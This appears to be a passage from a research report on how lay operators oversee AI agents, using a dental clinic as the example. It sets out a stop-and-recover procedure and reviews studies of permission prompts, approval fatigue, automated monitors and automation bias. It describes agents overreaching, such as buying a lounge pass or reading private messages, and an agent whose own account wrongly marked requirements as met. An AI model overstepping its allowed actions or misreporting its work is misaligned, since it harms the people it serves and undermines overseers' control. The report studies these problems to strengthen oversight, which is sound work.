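Holmback and colleagues also point out that they compared Simplified English with ordinary manuals, not with the best technical writing, so their experiments cannot show whether a clinic needs the 900-word dictionary or only a careful writer. The experiments did not isolate the effect of any one rule, so the advice to put one action in each step rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

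### From diagnosing the fault to acting on what is seen

Clear wording does not help if the manager opens the wrong procedure. Nuclear power stations once had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident, such as a burst pipe. The crew had to diagnose what had happened before they could choose one of these event-based procedures.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry changed to symptom-based procedures, in which the crew acts on what the instruments show. If the water level in the reactor is too low, the crew adds water, whether the cause is a burst pipe or a stuck valve. Massaiu explains in a study of emergency procedures that this lets a crew restore the plant's safety functions without diagnosing the cause.

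An event-based procedure for the clinic might begin "If an update has changed the agent's settings" or "If the agent has misread the waiting list". The manager would have to work out which of these had happened, which requires knowledge-based reasoning in Rasmussen's scheme. A symptom-based procedure would begin "If a patient has a new time that you did not ask for", which she can see in the appointment book. The symptom-based procedure also covers causes that nobody has thought of.

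The method relies on symptoms, so it cannot help with a silent defect until somebody notices it. Different faults can also look alike. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written in the years after the accident, judged the new approach promising in theory but warned that similar symptoms could lead operators to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. At the clinic, a gap at three o'clock may mean that the agent has moved the appointment or that the patient has cancelled it. Holding the texts is reasonable in both cases, but offering the slot to someone else is reasonable only if the patient has cancelled.

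Crews using symptom-based procedures still had to think. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) analysed 38 runs in which professional crews at two nuclear plants handled simulated emergencies chosen for their complexity. In some runs the procedure gave no guidance on finding a leak, and in others the crew could not reach the relevant procedure by following the instructions they had.

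In one emergency, the crews restored the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor, then returned to an earlier procedure, as the rules required. Some steps in that procedure would have undone the repair. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. A lay operator who had learned only to follow written procedures would probably have carried them out.

Vague wording caused trouble even for professionals. One caution allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most did not realise they had a choice, and most waited until the plant reached a limit for which the guidance was more explicit. A procedure for the manager should therefore give a number or a clock time instead of a phrase like "if things get worse".

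Most crews performed well overall, but in every scenario at least one crew (about 10%) had difficulty finding the problem and responding to it. These were trained teams of four or five people, so someone working alone with a few hours' training needs a procedure that leaves less to work out.

Long procedures also slow operators down. Kang and Lee, who are designing a computerised alternative for nuclear plants, note that operators using fixed procedures have to search for the steps that apply and ignore the rest, which adds work and delays decisions. The clinic can avoid most of that searching by keeping its emergency procedure to one page.

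### Skipped steps and interruptions

A correct procedure can still fail if the reader skips a step. Pilots use checklists to prevent this, but in *Cockpit Checklists*, a field study of airline crews, Degani and Wiener note that misuse or non-use of the normal checklist is often cited as a major factor in accidents. They examined the length and layout of checklists and the limits of the people using them. In a report for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1991) also considered the effect of production pressure, which would be familiar to anyone running a busy front desk.

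Interruptions are a common reason for skipping steps. One pilot, interrupted while preparing for a flight, jumped ahead to the next checklist to start an auxiliary power unit and forgot to go back. *Checklist interruption and resumption* examined the conversation of 14 crews during a full simulated mission and found that the length of interruptions mattered but their number did not. The manager may therefore be more likely to lose her place after ten minutes with an anxious patient than after a glance at the telephone.

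Putting the urgent steps first can limit the damage from interruptions. Suppose interruptions at the desk come at random, every six minutes on average. The manager then has an 85% chance of finishing one minute's work undisturbed, but only a 19% chance of finishing ten minutes'. If the urgent steps fit into the first minute, most interruptions will come after the agent has stopped. She can then find her place from the ticked boxes on paper and use the visible signs to confirm that the last step worked.

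The supervisor should also memorize the first steps, in case she doesn't have the page at hand. Airlines have been reducing what crews must remember. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing by an aviation safety consultancy, each emergency typically has only one to three steps to memorize.

### When no procedure fits

A procedure fails when it has no steps for the situation. PRISM quotes an airline policy that allows for such situations and states that "the crew's best judgment and experience should prevail". This is sensible for pilots, but the same sentence would be useless in the manager's procedure because she has no comparable experience of software.

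A lay operator can instead fall back on the stop-and-call rule, provided that nothing gets worse after the stop while she waits for an expert. Nuclear procedures have a similar aim. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes them as taking the plant to a long-term safe state until experts can intervene.

A nuclear plant reaches a safe state because engineers designed it to and because the crew keeps cooling the reactor, which still produces heat after it shuts down. An AI agent has no safe state unless its supplier builds one. The table shows what could happen at the clinic if a simple stop button cut the agent off at whatever point it had reached in its work.

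| What the agent is doing | What the stop leaves behind | What would make the stop safer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Tom Birch from 3:00 to 2:00; it has deleted the old booking but not made the new one | Tom has no appointment | The system finishes a change or undoes it, and never leaves half |
| Telling Ana Ruiz about her new time; the text has not gone | Ana comes at the old time | A list of patients who have a new time but no message |
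| Sorting the morning's email | A message about a swollen face lies unread | Someone reads the inbox at once |
| Sending a patient's record to the wrong address; it has gone | The stranger still has the record | A delay or an approval before the message goes |

The first two harms come from the stop itself, and the supplier can prevent most of them by making the agent finish or undo the change it is making. The manager should not have to judge whether it is a good moment to stop, because that would require her to understand what the agent is doing.

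The unread email weakens the earlier argument that the clinic can safely stop the agent because email can wait for an afternoon. Most email can wait that long, but a message about swelling needs attention sooner. If the agent normally passes such messages to the dentist, the manager has to do so after a stop, but may assume that the system is harmless once stopped.

In the last case the stop comes too late, as it did for the misdirected record discussed earlier. Safeguards for actions that cannot be undone have to come beforehand, by delaying the action, requiring approval or not letting the agent act at all. But requiring approval for every email would soon cause approval fatigue.

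A safe stop is therefore a good fallback for the manager only if the supplier has built one and somebody takes over the agent's urgent work. If either condition isn't met, stopping may still be better than letting the agent continue, but she has no simple rule for telling when it is.

### A stop-and-recover page for the clinic

The page below assumes two controls. "Hold all" stops every text, email and order from leaving the clinic. "Stop agent" makes the agent finish or undo the change it is making and start nothing new. The telephone numbers are invented.

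> **STOP THE AGENT**
>
> **Use this page if:**
>
> - a patient has a new time that you did not ask for
> - a message went to the wrong person
> - you do not recognise an order
> - the agent did something that you cannot explain
>
> **FIRST MINUTE**
>
> ☐ 1. Press **Hold all**. The box turns green.
>
> ☐ 2. Press **Stop agent**. The word STOPPED appears.
>
> If either sign is missing after one minute, ring the agent helpline: 555-0142, day or night. Say: "Our agent will not stop."
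>
> **THEN**
>
> ☐ 3. Read the new emails. If a patient reports pain, swelling or bleeding, fetch the dentist.
>
> ☐ 4. Press **Print changes**. Today's list comes out of the printer.
>
> ☐ 5. Circle each change that you did not ask for.
>
> ☐ 6. Circle each line marked UNFINISHED.
>
> If you circled more than five lines, do not correct them. Ring the agent helpline.
>
> **CORRECT EACH CIRCLED LINE**
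>
> ☐ 7. If an appointment is wrong, ring the patient to agree a time. Write the time in the appointment book.
>
> ☐ 8. If an order is wrong, ring the dental shop to cancel it: 555-0163.
>
> ☐ 9. If a message went to the wrong person, ring the owner: 555-0117.
>
> **RESTART**
>
> ☐ 10. Ring the agent helpline. If they do not agree to a restart, leave the agent stopped.
>
> ☐ 11. Open **Held items**. Delete each wrong message and each wrong order.
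>
> ☐ 12. Press **Release**. The box turns white.
>
> ☐ 13. Press **Start agent**. The word RUNNING appears.
>
> **If a step does not work, or you are not sure, do no more steps. Ring the agent helpline.**

The page begins with symptoms, so the manager does not need to know what has gone wrong. The fourth symptom covers situations nobody listed. It will cause some unnecessary stops, and if these become frequent, the owner and the supplier should look at what puzzles her before telling her to stop less often.

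She only has to memorise steps 1 and 2. Holding messages comes first because she can still send them later but cannot recall them once they are sent. Holding also gives the agent time to finish or undo a booking without any text leaving the clinic.

The emails come before the appointment book because a swollen face is more urgent than a wrong appointment time. The printed list covers one day, or 100 actions, which is about as much as she can read between patients. When she rings before restarting, the helpline should check earlier days for the same fault.

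"More than five" replaces a phrase such as "many changes", which could leave her as unsure as the nuclear crews were about conditions that "degraded". Five is a guess, but above some number of changes, correcting the bookings by hand takes longer than having the supplier restore them and creates new mistakes.

The clinic has two suppliers, one for the agent and one for gloves and anaesthetic. The page refers to the "agent helpline" and the "dental shop" so that each word has only one meaning. It also never sends her back to an earlier step, as the nuclear procedure would have done, because she might undo a correction there.

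Step 11 prevents an easily overlooked mistake. The wrong texts are still on hold when she finishes correcting the appointments. If she pressed "Release" first, the patients she had just telephoned would receive the wrong times.

The last line applies to every step, because a writer cannot foresee where a reader will get stuck. The trainer could find some of those places by testing the page with the receptionist on a practice system. The trainer could give her the page without explanation, interrupt her for ten minutes after step 5, and keep the green box from appearing on the second attempt. If she hesitates or goes on without the green box, the clinic should rewrite that part and try it on someone who has not seen it.

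## Experiments with people supervising AI agents and checking AI advice

In the experiments described so far, operators worked with switch panels, defibrillators and maintenance cards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran controlled studies in which people supervised AI agents or checked advice from language models. Most of these studies are small, and only one recruited people much like the clinic's office manager.

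### Deciding what an agent may do

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. In a session of about eleven minutes, they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. A plain sentence described each action, so participants did not have to interpret technical names.

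Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had judged the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these kinds and ran automatically.

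| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing the rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

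People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. The gap between them and the people who had to approve or block each action is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between them and the automated-review group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

The rules gave little protection because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a later permission prompt, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. They approved 133 cases of overreach this way, while only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every case of overreach without blocking any necessary action. Participants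 could not have known this when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

The approval rate was high partly because people who disliked an action enough to rule it out never saw a prompt for it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. But the rule-writers still blocked 20 percentage points less overreach, even though the share in the table includes everything their "never" rules stopped. Before the session, Yan had asked everyone how they would want an agent to handle similar situations. In 56 cases a rule-writer had answered "never" but then set an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the rule-writer approved the action when the prompt appeared. Perhaps people see a request as already half approved when it arrives under their own rule, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

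Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nobody had told the agent to ring the airport to confirm the flight, but 88% of the people who reviewed every action allowed the call, and they may have been glad of it. Excluding that call lowers the groups' approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order. People have less obvious reason to welcome an agent reading their private messages, yet 17 of the 23 rule-writers who got a prompt about this allowed it, compared with 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action.

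The experiment also bears on the earlier calculation of predictive value. In the automated-review group, 70% of the prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the group that approved everything. If people took prompts more seriously when more of them were true, automated review should have led to more blocking, but it led to slightly less. An eleven-minute session may be too short for anyone to notice the difference. The prompts also had the same neutral wording in every group, which didn't indicate when an action went beyond the participant's request. A prompt that begins "You did not ask for this" might work better, though Yan didn't try one.

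Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control. The clinic's owner therefore can't rely on the manager's feeling of being in charge of the agent to judge how well the manager is protected.

Assignment to groups was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people only for the rule-writing group, and 19 of its 35 members joined at this stage. These late recruits might have differed from the other participants, but they did not cause the result. In the 94 usable records from before that point, the rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved everything. Participants had no real money or messages at stake and received no training.

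The manager's original limits on clinical advice and on patients in pain work like "never" rules. Her $400 limit on orders is an "ask" rule, and Yan's results suggest she will approve many of the requests it triggers. Yan proposes narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients and asking about messages to new ones. The manager could let the agent reorder anything on the clinic's usual list in the usual quantity, have it ask before ordering any new item, and forbid it to email more than twenty patients at once.

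Software then has to enforce those rules. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by kind of action, based on their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered. For the mass email, a fixed cap in the clinic's mail system would be safer than a rule that depends on such sorting.

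### Finding a silent defect

Yan's participants could read about each case of overreach in the prompt, but an operator gets no such description of a silent defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people find silent defects in computer code. Their 36 participants knew at least basic Python, a programming language, and completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

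Participants found and corrected 28 of 71 silent defects. People who rated their Python skill higher did better.

| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

These percentages are imprecise. The six beginners each had two silent defects, and together they corrected two of the 12, or 16.7%. One more correction would have raised the figure to 25%. The upward trend is statistically detectable, but its size is uncertain.

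People who often handed long tasks to an AI agent showed no detectable advantage over those who rarely did, either in thoroughness or in the number of defects they corrected. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit from this experience, though it was large enough to detect the link with Python skill.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated how sure they were that their solution met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the correction. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative. Sixteen people corrected one silent defect and missed the other, and they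 rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task they got right. The clinic's owner might learn more by asking the manager whether she checked today's bookings more or less carefully than usual than by asking whether she is sure they are correct.

In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they had done more than run the required check. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

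In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these, like some of the students in the spacecraft experiment, they did not see what the evidence meant. In four more cases they recognised the defect but failed to correct it.

The manager can use the same distinction between a general check and one aimed at a particular mistake. The examples below are invented.

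| Silent defect | A check that misses it | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A root canal in a half-hour slot | The appointment book shows no clash | Read the length of every root canal booked for tomorrow |
| An order for gloves in a size nobody wears | The total is under $400 | Compare the order with the box on the shelf |
| An email that gives the wrong holiday opening hours | The email is polite and well written | Compare the hours with the notice on the door |
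| A family's appointments on three different days | Each person has an appointment | Look up the families who always come in together |

She can draw on her eleven years at the desk to write most of the right-hand column without knowing anything about software, but a trainer who knew only the agent could not have written it.

After their first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. They had corrected 28% of the silent defects in that round, and they corrected 51% in the next. They checked about as often as before but recognised far more of the defects. The share corrected ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but the improvement held when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback. The manager's half-day session already includes such feedback,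 and this result is a small further reason to keep it.

Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. People may relax as soon as the agent gets something right. However, only six people contributed to the lower figure, and across the whole study participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. The finding justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to support a rule about how often to remind people.

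If this finding holds up, it weakens one reason for planting a fault in the clinic's records every month, which is to remind the manager to check. On the earlier figures, the agent completes about 199 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a reminder that wears off after one success would wear off long before it was needed. The planted fault would still test whether she is checking, which can't be judged from her confidence or a clean record.

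### Displays for reviewing an agent's work

Better displays might help people who lack the time or skill to check everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user can watch, approve actions or take over. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

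In the initial study, participants ran several tasks at once. The agent's text and screenshots were so long and repetitive that people found it hard to return to a task after looking away. The agent and its user together got one attempt in nine wrong when adding a pizza to an online basket, and ten in twelve wrong when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items, but the basket held two.

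The researchers then tried several summaries. Participants found the fewest errors when given a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method seemed reasonable. A reasonable method can still produce a wrong answer, as when the agent looks in the correct part of a website but does not scroll down far enough.

The final study tested a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the original list of steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

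| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when the participant spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People spotted errors faster with the new display, but they did not spot more of them. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Correct judgements rose slightly because fewer people rejected an answer that was right. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display.

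The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A daily summary at the clinic that reads "14 bookings checked ✓" would have the same flaw if the agent wrote it. The manager could instead check the agent's work against a list taken from the appointment book, showing each treatment next to the length of its slot.

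With only twelve participants, the researchers could detect only large effects. The five-minute guideline for each task also gave people more time than they would usually spend. Some participants did the task themselves in the browser, which is a reliable way to check an agent but takes the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors, like the office manager, know their own work better than they know the technology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

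| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the advice was right, and by more than 25 when it was wrong. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images with wrong advice wrong. An employer who had seen only the results with correct advice would have concluded that a beginner could do the job as well as an experienced radiologist.

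These radiologists received no AI training as part of the experiment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

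Physicians who received only sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. Those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of research.

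So doctors were still susceptible to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, which is far longer than anything a small clinic could offer. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. According to its registration, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, every doctor had to complete the training before taking part. The course may have done nothing against automation bias, if untrained doctors would also have lost 14 points, or it may have halved the loss, if they would have lost 28.

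To test whether the course protects doctors from flawed advice, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take the course and others to skip it, then give flawed advice to half of each group. The course would have worked if flawed advice lowered the trained doctors' scores less than the untrained doctors' scores. Other recent studies also lack an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians, all of them trained in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), the second-year medical students all heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before working on a diagnosis with a chatbot.

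Skitka's experiment with older automation is still the closest to such a comparison. In it, a lesson on automation bias made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. A general course on language models may not have the same effect, and a course on writing good prompts might even make people rely more on the answers.

### Signals from outside the system

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a change to the screen instead of more training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other showed an accuracy rating for the current recommendation, with a red, yellow or green light.

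Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. All participants were required to have at least ten hours of instruction in language models, according to FindATrial, a directory of clinical trials. The cues therefore helped physicians who were already trained, but it is unknown whether they would help untrained people as much.

The light was based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families, and it could be red even when ChatGPT's recommendation sounded convincing. This may explain why it helped when the green ticks in Magentic-UI, which repeated the agent's own account, did not. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

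A physician could also have raised their score by obeying the light without thinking harder about the patient. In that case the light gave physicians better advice without making them better at checking it, and it would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The light is in effect an alarm, with its own false alarms and missed errors. Since the physicians always saw both cues together, we can't tell from the trial whether the light would work without the general accuracy figure.

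At the clinic, the supplier could have a different model compare each outgoing email with the clinic's price list and opening hours, and flag any that don't match. A fixed rule would be even better for catching a root canal booked into a half-hour slot, because a program can compare two numbers without a language model.

Giving reasons for a recommendation is a less dependable remedy. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase doctors' trust in AI, including in its wrong recommendations.

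In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with advice from a language model, presented in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to conflict with the finding that a flowchart of the agent's steps helped people least. One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists could read the scan and check each step against it, whereas someone looking at a flowchart of web searches can judge only whether the steps sound sensible.

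The same distinction applies to reasons the clinic's agent might give. The manager has nothing to look up if the agent says "I chose this slot to balance the afternoon," but anyone who knows that a root canal takes 90 minutes can spot the mistake if it says "I allowed 30 minutes for the root canal."

### What beginners understand of an agent's work

A beginner with an agent can produce work that looks like an expert's. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half of them, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general hints and short samples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later have to answer questions about their code and extend it without the agent.

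Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less. They could accept or reject each edit, and the agent summarised what it had done, but this did not make up for not writing the code themselves. Those who pasted in the task description and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. This last finding is only a correlation, and students who already understood little may have had no better way to work.

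When the students had to add new features without the agent, those who had used it seemed to do slightly better, because they started from more complete code. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse. Most of them still preferred the agent for its speed and ease.

The researchers tested every student's knowledge of web programming at the start. Students who knew more built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, beginners' games were as good as experts', but the beginners understood less of what they had submitted. The similar quality of the games matches the mammogram experiment, where differences in skill hardly showed as long as the advice was right.

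The clinic's owner will have the same difficulty judging the manager's successor. Even if the successor has never booked patients by hand, the appointment book will look just as tidy until the agent makes a mistake that only an experienced person would notice. To find out whether the successor can supervise the agent, the owner has to test her on planted faults or have her book a morning's patients herself.

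The experiment measured understanding rather than error detection. A lay operator needs to understand the result, not the agent's code.

Beginners do notice some kinds of problem. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year students recorded their use of AI in a software engineering course. The students reported stepping in 172 times to change something. In 74.4% of these cases, the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too general or went beyond the project. Only 16.9% involved an error of fact, logic or format.

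The students' journals were reports, not a controlled test, and could include only the problems the students had noticed. Errors may be rare in the journals because the AI made few or because the students missed them. Still, the pattern fits what we would expect from people who know what they want from a piece of work but lack the expertise to verify it. The manager is better placed than the students because she knows both her trade and what she wants from the work.

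### Which knowledge helps people catch errors

The evidence that knowledge helps operators is stronger for knowledge of the task than for knowledge of AI in general or of the particular tool. People with more Python skill were better at finding silent defects in Python code, and people with more experience of reading mammograms were better at resisting wrong suggestions about them. Students' scores on the web programming quiz predicted how well they understood what their agent had written. These studies could not assign experience at random, so the skilled participants may have done better because they were also more careful or more interested. But the same pattern appeared in three kinds of work, and an operator obviously needs to know what a correct answer looks like to recognise an error.

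Familiarity with an AI tool is a weak safeguard. Frequent users of agents in Dissanayake's study were no better at finding defects, and the technology workers in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Shakiba and Chaffey cite a study by Huynh and Nguyen in which familiarity with AI could encourage students to accept its output uncritically, while AI literacy could lead them to verify it. If that is right, years of daily use may make an operator quicker without making her safer. She still needs to know the controls so that she can stop the agent, although knowing them won't show her that a booking is wrong.

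The value of general knowledge about AI is still unknown, because the trials that included a course gave it to all participants. A short lesson can at least teach an operator to check fluent text against a source, which she might not think to do, but not which source to use or what it should contain.

Knowing the task does not always stop people from accepting errors either. The most experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, and people in Yan's experiment approved overreach they fully understood. All these studies also contained far more errors than an operator would normally meet. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, and half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group of the Pakistani trial were wrong. People who meet one harmful action in 200 will probably check less, so these detection rates may be higher than a clinic could expect.

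If the clinic's owner has to choose between the office manager, who distrusts computers, and a new receptionist who uses AI agents every day at home, on this evidence he should choose the manager. He can teach her the controls in a morning. Before the receptionist covers for her, he should make sure the receptionist knows how long each treatment takes, which patients cannot wait and what the clinic usually orders.

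## Usage records and surveys from systems in service

The office manager will answer permission prompts and alarms for months or years, whereas most experiments last an hour or two. Records from systems in service cover longer periods and real work. For AI agents, these records come almost entirely from software developers, because people use agents most for coding. Prompts are a standard part of that work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions while the agent is running.

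### How often people approve

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and tests software on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described approval fatigue.

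Such a rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose the clinic's agent asked permission for all 2,000 of its actions in four weeks, and 10 of them were harmful. A manager could approve 97% of the requests by reading every one and refusing the 10 harmful ones and another 50 that she didn't want. She could also approve 97% by refusing 60 at random without reading any, which would usually stop none of the harmful ones.

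The 97% approval rate also excludes requests that users never see because of their settings. By June 2026, half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If users mostly silence routine requests, the remaining ones are less routine, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying.

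Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

To measure whether people notice a harmful request, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

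The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, in which a language model judges each action before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those 937. The check allowed 6 commands that testers stopped.

If the manager did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions in four weeks. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the overreach, but they read plain descriptions and faced a case of overreach every two or three requests. Anthropic's testers each faced only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to what happens at work.

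Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though Anthropic does not report whether the commands appeared at random times. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop would be due to differences between testers. The manager, at five or six alarms a day, would reach her fiftieth in about two weeks. She would have had several nights' rest by then, so her performance may drop less, or later.

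Other features of the test could have pushed the result either way. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The comparison includes only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how many harmless ones the automated check would have stopped. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making that check the default for most individual and small-team accounts from August 2026, but it is hard to attribute a catch rate of one in seven to the company's interest, because the testers' task was simple and the count leaves little room for interpretation.

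Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and counted those with serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The share was 6.3% where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% where the automated check was on. This is weaker evidence than the test with the planted command, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm.

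The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its earlier post conceded that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The test suggests that few people still do so after 50 prompts, even among those who think they do.

### What changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, according to an analysis of sessions that Anthropic published in February 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with many hundreds of sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

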